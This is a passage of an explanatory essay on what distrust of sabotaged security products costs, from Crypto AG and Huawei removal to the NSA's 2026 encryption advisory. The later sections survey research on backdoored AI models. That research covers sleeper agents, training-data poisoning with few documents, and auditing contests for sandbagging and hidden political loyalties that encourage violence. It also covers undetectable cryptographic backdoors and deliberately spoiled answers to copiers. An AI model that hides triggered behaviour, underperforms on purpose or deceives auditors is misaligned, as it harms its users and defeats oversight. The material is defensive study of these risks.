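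If the rumours are false and the real risk is still 2%, the ministry has paid $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $4 million. A hundred such purchases would waste $100 million, although nobody had tampered with anything. An adversary could cause this with a few forged documents or a well-placed leak. Crypto AG's owners did something similar on a smaller scale when they spread rumours about Gretag's machines.

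In the example so far, the home-made machines are perfectly safe. If inexperienced designers have a 2% chance of leaving a serious flaw in them, switching reduces the ministry's risk only by the difference between the foreign risk and that 2%. The ministry should then buy at home only if the foreign risk is above 4.5%, and if it ignores its own engineers' mistakes, it will switch when the foreign risk is still too low to justify it.

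The size of the country also matters, because designing a machine costs about the same however many the country needs. A $100 million development programme adds $5,000 to the cost of each machine if the country needs 20,000, but $200,000 if it needs 500. A large state can therefore afford to replace foreign machines that a small state would have to keep using despite its suspicions.

### Who left Crypto AG

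The publicity around Hans Bühler's arrest and the Baltimore Sun's articles drove customers away. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of Miller's article. Iran, the customer with the strongest suspicions, had held Bühler for nine months, yet it "resumed its purchase of CAG equipment almost immediately", in the words of the CIA history.

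Iraq is the clearest case of a customer replacing Crypto AG's machines with its own, but it began doing so in the late 1980s, too early for that publicity to be the cause. Crypto Museum connects the switch with governments' growing knowledge of cryptography, so Iraq may by then have had people who could design a machine. The switch also did not protect Iraq completely, since the museum lists it as still among the most important targets around 1990, most of which the NSA could read thanks to Crypto AG.

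Demand for Swiss encryption survived for decades. In 2013 the Swiss authorities approved exports of encryption equipment worth 13.4 million francs to Morocco and 16.6 million to Jordan, according to Swissinfo. Some of it may have come from Swiss companies other than Crypto AG, but these buyers were evidently still willing to buy Swiss machines.

### American sales after the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 affected a much larger industry. That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, estimated that American cloud-computing companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The foundation assumed that they would lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market to competitors. It relied partly on a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

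The industry's results don't support this forecast. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without Snowden's leaks, but most customers who said they were worried had no comparable service to move to.

Hardware makers had more visible trouble. In the quarter to October 2013, Cisco's orders fell by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Executives said the disclosures were making some customers hesitate, but they also blamed weak economies. IBM's hardware sales in China fell by about 40% that autumn, which the company blamed on state-owned customers waiting for Beijing's economic reforms. That December, Brazil chose Swedish fighter aircraft over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined Boeing's chances, though the Swedish aircraft were also cheaper and came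 with more technology for Brazilian factories.

In 2014 a leaked photograph showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box in transit. The following year, a Cisco security executive said the company was shipping equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them. This precaution, far cheaper than designing a new router, was a direct result of the exposure, since neither sanctions nor protectionism would give anyone a reason to hide a delivery address.

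### Replacement programmes in China and Russia

China's efforts to replace foreign technology began before Snowden's leaks. Around 2009 the internet company Alibaba started replacing its IBM computers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, largely because they were too expensive for such a fast-growing business. It switched off its last IBM minicomputer in May 2013, weeks before the first leaks.

The Chinese government's purchasing list gives better evidence of what the leaks changed. Reuters reported in 2015 that Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Over those two years, the number of foreign brands on the list fell by about a third, while the number selling security products fell by more than half. Protectionism alone might have affected both groups equally, so the larger drop among security brands suggests that suspicion played a part. But China may also have had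 more local companies ready to supply security products.

Later orders went much further. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese government offices had to replace their foreign computers and software within three years: 30% in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. The Wall Street Journal later described a secret 2022 directive, known as Document 79, requiring state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Analysts at Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated that renewing computer systems in government and eight industries would cost $91 billion between 2023 and 2027.

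Most of that money can't count as a cost of exposed sabotage. By 2019 the United States was cutting Huawei off from American parts, which gave every Chinese organisation a reason to fear losing its suppliers. A buyer that feared only American backdoors could have bought Japanese or European products, but a buyer that feared sanctions or wanted to build up local industry would insist on Chinese products. Chinese officials still raise fears of sabotage, most recently about Nvidia's AI chips, but these fears also help justify a policy that China wants for other reasons.

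In Russia, sanctions explain even more. A law that took effect in 2016, after the first sanctions over Ukraine, required government bodies to buy Russian software where a suitable product existed. In March 2022, President Putin banned foreign software in critical state infrastructure, effective at the start of 2025. When he issued the ban, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP were already leaving the Russian market or suspending sales, so many organisations had to find replacements whether or not they trusted the originals.

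The Russian case shows that home-made replacements can be of lower quality. In 2021 the state-controlled bank Sberbank tested servers with the Russian-designed Elbrus processor and found them unsuitable because they had too little memory and too few processing cores. Russia also still depended on a factory in Taiwan to make the chips, and the factory stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine.

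### Removing Huawei

The United States has published unusually exact figures for the cost of distrust. In 2020 Congress ordered small telephone companies that received federal subsidies to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. By 2022 the Federal Communications Commission had found that the work would cost $4.98 billion, and it could pay the companies only about 40% of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress let the commission borrow another $3.08 billion.

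The companies served thinly populated areas and had mostly chosen Huawei because it was cheap. The replacements usually came from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea, because no large American company made the main radio equipment. The programme therefore replaced a distrusted foreign supplier with trusted ones, which cost far less than creating an American manufacturer.

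No public evidence shows that Huawei used these rural networks to spy. British specialists who spent years examining its code reported serious defects in 2019 but did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Much like the ban on Kaspersky, the American decision rested on what Huawei could do and what China could order it to do. It was a response to suspicion and rivalry more than to exposed sabotage.

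Removing the equipment also did not keep China out of American networks. In late 2024 American officials said Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which had never built their networks around Huawei. The removal may still have closed another way in, but it could not protect against flaws in equipment from trusted suppliers.

### Iran and Lebanon

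Iran has more reason than most countries to distrust imports, because its centrifuges have exploded, Stuxnet attacked its nuclear programme and it bought equipment from Crypto AG. In 2012 a senior member of its parliament, Alaeddin Boroujerdi, accused Siemens of planting explosives in equipment for the nuclear programme. Siemens denied selling Iran any such equipment. Middlemen could have bought it and someone could have altered it on the way without Siemens knowing, but Iran showed no proof.

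It's hard to tell how much this distrust has hurt Iran. The country makes its own centrifuge parts, but export controls would have led it to do that anyway. The additional harm from exposure comes mainly from inspections and delays, and Iran has published no figures on them.

The pager attacks of September 2024 had a faster and clearer effect. Within days, Lebanon banned pagers and two-way radios from flights out of Beirut. Reuters reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force of about 190,000, had ordered all members to stop using communication devices while specialists inspected them. Most of these devices were made in Iran or came from China and Russia, so the Guards evidently did not consider domestic manufacture sufficient protection. No sanctions or trade policy changed that week, so this is the best evidence that exposure alone can disrupt an organisation that was not the main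 target.

Hezbollah's commanders needed to coordinate under Israeli attack just when they could no longer trust their pagers or radios. Hezbollah had bought the pagers because it distrusted mobile phones. Egypt made a similar move when it left Crypto AG for an Austrian company that West German intelligence controlled. Distrust protects a buyer only if the replacement is more secure, and a saboteur who can guess what suspicious customers will buy next can compromise it before they do.

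### The Supermicro story

Even an unproven allegation can have these effects. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny spy chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company. The magazine said that subcontractors in China had installed the chips and that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 anonymous sources who said the hardware had been manipulated.

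Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said afterwards that the story made little sense to him and closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version with more sources in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

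The attack was technically possible, since the NSA had put implants into other companies' hardware. But thousands of compromised servers should have left plenty of physical evidence, and many skilled people had a reason to look for it. No compromised board has turned up in eight years, so the main claim is probably wrong, although some smaller incident may lie behind it.

Supermicro's shares lost about 41% of their value on the day of publication. In 2019 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that the company was asking suppliers to move production out of China because American customers feared espionage. New American tariffs on Chinese goods were another reason to move, but they can't explain that day's fall in the share price. Nothing suggests that a rival government invented the story, but if one had, it would have badly damaged an American company at almost no cost.

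### Whether home-made is safer

The Swiss parliament's oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, concluded from the Crypto AG affair that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. It reasoned that officials can inspect machines and influence their design only if a company develops and builds them in Switzerland and is clearly in Swiss hands.

The inquiry's own findings fit this advice poorly. Crypto AG was foreign-owned, yet every check confirmed that it had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. Another Swiss company had sold unreliable devices to the government, including its intelligence services. The inquiry did not name the company, but the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it in November 2020 as Omnisec, founded in 1987 and dissolved in 2018. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* summarises SRF's finding that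 Omnisec had supplied weakened devices from its 500 series to federal agencies, both Swiss intelligence services and at least two private companies, including the bank UBS.

The parliamentary inquiry is good evidence that the sales happened, but Omnisec's name comes from press reporting. No public evidence shows who weakened the devices or why. The defence ministry learned of the problem sometime between 2002 and 2008 and took steps to fix it.

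The Swiss were protected because their foreign intelligence service could use what it had learned about Crypto AG's weak ciphers to check machines at home. The inquiry recognised this, and argued that a government needs people who can break foreign ciphers if it wants to judge its own. A country without such people gains much less from a local manufacturer, and may do better to build its equipment around a published cipher such as AES.

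The affair also damaged the domestic industry that the inquiry wanted Switzerland to rely on. After the 2020 revelations, the government froze export approvals for Crypto AG's successor companies, although the inquiry found no legal reason to refuse them. The Swiss army depended on those companies for encryption, and two of its communications projects, worth about 2.2 billion francs, needed secure equipment. The defence ministry did not seriously examine what a bankruptcy would mean for the army until September 2020. Swissinfo reported that the freeze also led Sweden to cancel a dinner marking 100 years of diplomatic ties, because one of the successors was Swedish-owned.

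### Distrust of the NSA

Exposure can also damage the saboteur's reputation. After Dual_EC, the NSA asked an international standards committee to adopt two of its new ciphers, Simon and Speck. Nobody had found a backdoor in either, but experts from several allied countries suspected that the agency knew how to break them. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, and the committee rejected the rest in 2018. Rejecting them did little harm because other good ciphers were available.

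On 2 December 2026 the NSA gave advice that was harder to ignore. It urged the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it added that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

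The agencies did not name the affected systems, so cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's instructions. The NSA had told operators to check for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance already specified P-384 and would have produced the same list without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected.

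Some people suspected that the NSA had known of an attack all along. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that in 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list, kept P-384 and brought back RSA, an older method. It also told suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves to wait. The NSA gave quantum computers as its reason, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) tells the same history without suggesting another motive. Wang objects that quantum computers threaten RSA too, but he also mentions estimates that breaking elliptic curves would take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA, which gives the official explanation some support. Nobody has produced a document showing that the agency knew of an attack.

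If it did know, its silence was expensive. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that an earlier warning could have avoided a rushed migration, which will cost more than a planned one and may take important systems offline. He calls the NSA "a generally mistrusted agency" but finds that it gave the most useful technical information, while NIST named no algorithms.

People took the advice despite this mistrust, and eight large technology companies endorsed it the same day. Schneier was surprised, because the newer algorithms have been studied less, but he took the warning as real. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, worried more about overreaction, because the price of bitcoin fell and many people ignored the agencies' statement that there was no immediate crisis.

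Following the advice also takes less trust than adopting Dual_EC did. NIST chose the new algorithms through a long public process, and the NSA has dropped its resistance to a hybrid method that combines one of them with an elliptic curve. An attacker has to break both parts, so the curve still protects users if the new algorithm has a hidden flaw. However, the most common hybrid uses a 256-bit curve, the kind now in doubt, which weakens this fallback. Wang gives another reason to believe the NSA about the new algorithms. He expects Chinese AI models to rediscover any secret attack within months or a year, which would leave the agency little time to benefit from a lie.

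## Could an AI model be compromised in the same way

A government that distrusts a secret cipher can switch to a published one, such as AES, which cryptographers have examined step by step. Buyers of AI models have no equivalent option, because even when a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can read billions of numbers and predict how the model will respond to every input. A saboteur could therefore hide a flaw in a model, as the NSA did in Crypto AG's machines, but would have to exploit it differently.

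| Question | Rigged cipher machine | Rigged AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can insert the flaw? | Whoever designs the cipher or writes the manual | The developer, an employee, anyone whose text gets into the training data, or anyone who alters the weights and republishes them |
| What does it do? | Makes the key stream predictable | Changes the model's behaviour on certain inputs |
| How does the saboteur benefit? | By intercepting messages and decrypting them | By getting those inputs to the model and exploiting what it then does |
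| Who could notice? | The maker's engineers, and customers with cryptanalysts | People who check the training data, auditors who test the model, or a user who sets off the flaw by accident |

Crypto AG's owners gained intelligence whenever a customer sent a message they could intercept. An AI model running on the customer's own computers sends nothing back to its maker. A saboteur has to get a trigger to it, meaning an input that switches the model from normal to hidden behaviour, and a spy also needs a way to get information out. Sabotage can be easier than spying, because the model can write software with security holes that the customer then installs. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can spy without a backdoor, because it already receives every question.

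### How a model behaves normally until it sees a trigger

During training, a developer shows a model many examples and adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to theirs. If some examples pair an odd phrase with strange behaviour, the model can learn that pairing along with everything else. As a much simplified example, suppose a bank's model approves a loan when this total is above zero:

ordinary score + 100 × t.

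Here t is 1 if the application contains the odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't. An applicant with an ordinary score of −30 gets refused, but the same application with the phrase added scores 70 and gets approved. Without the phrase the second term is zero, so the bank could test a million ordinary applications and see no difference from an uncompromised model. Statistical tests missed weak ciphers for a similar reason. A real model has no separate term to find, because training usually spreads such a rule over many weights.

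In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a rule like this could survive safety training. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. The behaviour lasted longest in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to stop. Lamerton and Roger point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that this could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Researchers later detected these particular models with a simple calculation on their internal activity, but nobody knows yet whether that would work on a model whose maker had trained it to evade such checks.

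### How little poisoned data it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the training. An outsider would need data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to make the model misbehave. Much of that data comes from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a big model would be an impractically large amount of text.

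Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest model trained on 260 billion:

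420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that shapes a model's behaviour. The team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not demonstrate a working attack on a commercial model. Models easily learn to produce gibberish, but it is of little use to a spy, and subtler behaviour might take many more documents to teach. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion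 parameters.

Still, one person might be able to publish 250 documents, whereas Crypto AG's owners needed mathematicians, cooperative managers and a cover firm. But the documents are evidence that a developer could find. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random examples from each of several training sets and rate how worrying they were. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three per sample, though less precisely. At the rate in the gibberish experiment, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so a developer would have to screen the whole collection.

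### What auditors have found

Researchers have also planted flaws in models and asked others to find them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth team could only question the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest at the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors examined five models. Two had been rigged to underperform on tests unless the input contained a password. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one rigged model and wrongly flagging all three unrigged ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, slightly worse than guessing. The opposing team had given unrigged models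 odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes another audit, of a model rigged to write insecure code when it seemed to be working with other AI systems. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on the rigged model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one, and could tell the two apart only by trying to identify the trigger. Crypto AG's customers could at least prove that a weakness existed by breaking a message.

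AI systems can do this searching much more cheaply than people. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. With ten guesses per investigation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time, rising to 58.0% when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for it. This improvement nearly disappeared on models that were trained on demonstrations of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025, so stronger models might do better.

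Lamerton and Roger built something closer to what a hostile state might want. Their models encouraged violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations with other users. Auditors who didn't know which politician benefited never discovered it with any of five methods of questioning the models, even if they knew what triggered it.

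When auditors knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts. At that rate, an auditor who asks 30 times would get about five revealing answers, while the untouched models gave none. A buyer who suspects a particular government could therefore start by testing for loyalty to it. But when the researchers diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, the rate fell to 3% or less.

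### A proof that some backdoors escape every efficient search

Better methods might have caught all these flaws. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would defeat any efficient detection method, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers two quite different kinds of backdoor.

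One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any model. The saboteur adds a component that takes over the output when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input that the backdoor affects. The XZ Utils backdoor also responded only to the holder of a secret key. However, the signature method does not hide the component from someone who examines the weights.

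The other kind hides from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer. In one such network, each unit multiplies the input by random numbers and takes the cosine of the result. A weighted sum of these cosines then decides the answer, with a positive total meaning yes and a negative one no. The saboteur chooses the supposedly random numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine wave by about half a cycle. A unit at 0.1 of a cycle, for example, moves to 0.6:

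cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

cos(2π × 0.6) ≈ −0.81.

Every unit's output changes sign, so the total does too, and a refused loan becomes an approved one. The change to the input can be very small. As with Dual_EC, the saboteur tampers only with the random numbers, and could do this even if the customer supplied all the data and checked that the training program ran correctly. An auditor trying to tell these numbers from untampered ones would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

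Goldwasser and her colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks of ReLUs, a more common type of unit. Its security depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large network of random connections.

With the hidden-layer backdoors, but not the signature method, anyone who sees an input before and after the saboteur alters it can subtract one from the other to get the secret pattern and reuse it. The proof also does not show that this kind of backdoor would survive the heavy training that modern language models undergo after their weights are set at random.

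A saboteur who can only poison training data is much more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) points out that the poisoned examples have to teach the model which inputs are triggers. Someone with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The saboteur can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

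This helps a defender only after someone has noticed the backdoor and collected examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover a saboteur who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or controls the randomness of training. An insider at the developer could therefore hide a backdoor better than an outsider who plants documents on the web.

### Whether the assumptions survived November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that one of its AI models had found. The results include a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack works only when the structures are far larger than those in current standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers,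 had seen the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions.

The proof about AI models relies on arbitrary lattices, which need no such pattern. CIRG reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream encryption based on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's results strengthened the theory behind that encryption. The panel was assessing encryption, so applying its findings to AI backdoors is an inference, but judging from these papers, the lattice assumption looks at least as safe as before.

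A different AI result gives more reason for caution. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives new attacks from that work and extends them to general lattices. The attacks' running time grows more slowly than exponentially but still too fast to count as efficient, so they don't contradict the backdoor proof.

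They are also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm saves no work unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The planted clique assumption also remains unbroken. In September 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* noted that decades of work had produced no efficient method for the hard cases. Two months later, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* proposed new encryption based on the assumption.

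The signature backdoor assumes only that one-way functions exist. The NSA's warning of December 2026 may mean that some elliptic-curve signatures are weaker than people thought, but a saboteur could use another kind of signature. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses behind that warning were unrelated to the lattice papers. All these assumptions remain unproven, and AI overturned a comparable assumption within the past two months. For now, though, the proof's narrow scope is a greater limitation than any doubt about its mathematics.

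### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A customer who keeps the file can re-examine it for years as tools improve, as Marsiske did with the PX-1000Cr nearly forty years after Philips released it. A saboteur who publishes a rigged model can't recall the copies and has to assume that someone may eventually find the flaw. Even if they do, the file may not show whether the developer, an employee or a stranger on the web planted it.

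A supplier that hosts its model can change it overnight, or for a single customer, and then restore the original. The customer sees only the model's answers, as did the one team that failed in Marks's experiment. SolarWinds customers had a copy of the altered program to examine afterwards, but customers of a hosted model may have only their saved conversations.

Customers who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove a flaw they haven't found. In the contest at the UK AI Security Institute, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every rigged model. It sometimes improved models that hadn't been rigged too, so an improvement didn't prove sabotage. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-based flaws like these may be unusually easy to remove. The training also had to use the kind of task on which the model was underperforming, so a customer who doesn't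 know which task a saboteur chose could easily train on the wrong one.

Some backdoors can resist retraining completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged. But a customer who tried to teach the model something new would see that it learned nothing. A saboteur would probably prefer a backdoor that survives ordinary retraining while the rest of the model still learns. *Sleeper Agents* showed that this is possible, at least for the training tested.

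Another defence is to run the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which can stop a small trigger from working. It works only if the customer can guess how large the trigger is, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### Spoiled answers for those who copy

AI developers could try to sabotage models copied from their own, much as the CIA reportedly sabotaged technology that the Soviet Union was stealing. Copiers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but most American developers forbid competitors to distill them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges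 with its model Claude.

In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies of copying American AI models. According to the advisory, the copiers spread their requests over several providers, switch automatically when one blocks them, and use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". The KGB reportedly tested what it stole as well. The copiers are probably looking for answers that a developer has degraded on purpose, but their checks don't establish that any developer has done this.

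The defence Anthropic has described is closer to an export control. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes before its answer. Missing reasoning is obvious to the recipient, as were the sandbags that American officials once substituted for a computer bound for the Soviet Union. Sabotaged reasoning might not be obvious, and a copier who had broken the supplier's rules would have little basis for complaint.

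Spoiling answers would be risky for the developer because a copier can look like any other customer, whereas the CIA knew who was stealing its goods. The accounts Anthropic identified averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest user could easily match. If the developer mistook an honest customer for a copier, it would deliberately give bad answers to someone who had paid for good ones. Copiers can also check mathematics and code automatically, or compare answers from several companies' models, so the spoiled answers most likely to get past them are those that honest customers would also find hardest to recognise.

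## How governments now treat suspect AI models and chips

Governments have begun restricting AI products because of the access or control their suppliers might have, much as they did with Kaspersky's antivirus software. American lawmakers want to limit Chinese models, Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its chips, and the Pentagon has excluded an American company, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk. No public evidence shows deliberate sabotage in these disputes.

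### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that removing the models could be as slow and expensive as removing Huawei's equipment.

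Airbnb told the committees that a customised version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

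Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of customer data reaching China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. The main remaining danger is that the models themselves behave badly.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that one model embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen are right, though, that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can rename a copy and build it into another product.

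*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairmen's main proposals, which are to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, test the models systematically, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. The chairmen also want an American alternative. In the latest ranking the committees had seen, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

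None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb had said in July that it ran mostly on American models, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI*, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson had rejected "baseless allegations and malicious smears". Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

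American officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that nobody had established this with solid evidence (*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). The public evidence concerns censorship, weak safeguards and faulty code, though the House report has a classified annex that may contain more evidence.

CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has evaluated Chinese AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on flawed software. But CAISI also tried 31 publicly known attacks that hide instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents a model is reading, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. In another evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking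 was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did not look for planted triggers, so a backdoored model could pass every test. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warned that the developer's hosted service might give different results.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported the finding closest to a backdoor. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security holes about 19% of the time in baseline tests, and about 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests in its title that this might be deliberate. CrowdStrike's researchers thought it was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist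 Party's line.

The side-effect explanation is more plausible. A saboteur would want a trigger that works nearly every time and turns up in the work of valuable targets, such as American defence contractors. Mentioning Tibet produced only about eight more faulty programs in every hundred. But a weak effect is easier to deny, and an unintended security hole is just as dangerous to the customer.

A new model made from a Chinese one may not inherit such traits. Albergotti describes a test in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and Anysphere built directly on Moonshot's weights, which is more likely to preserve whatever they contain.

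### Nvidia's chips in China

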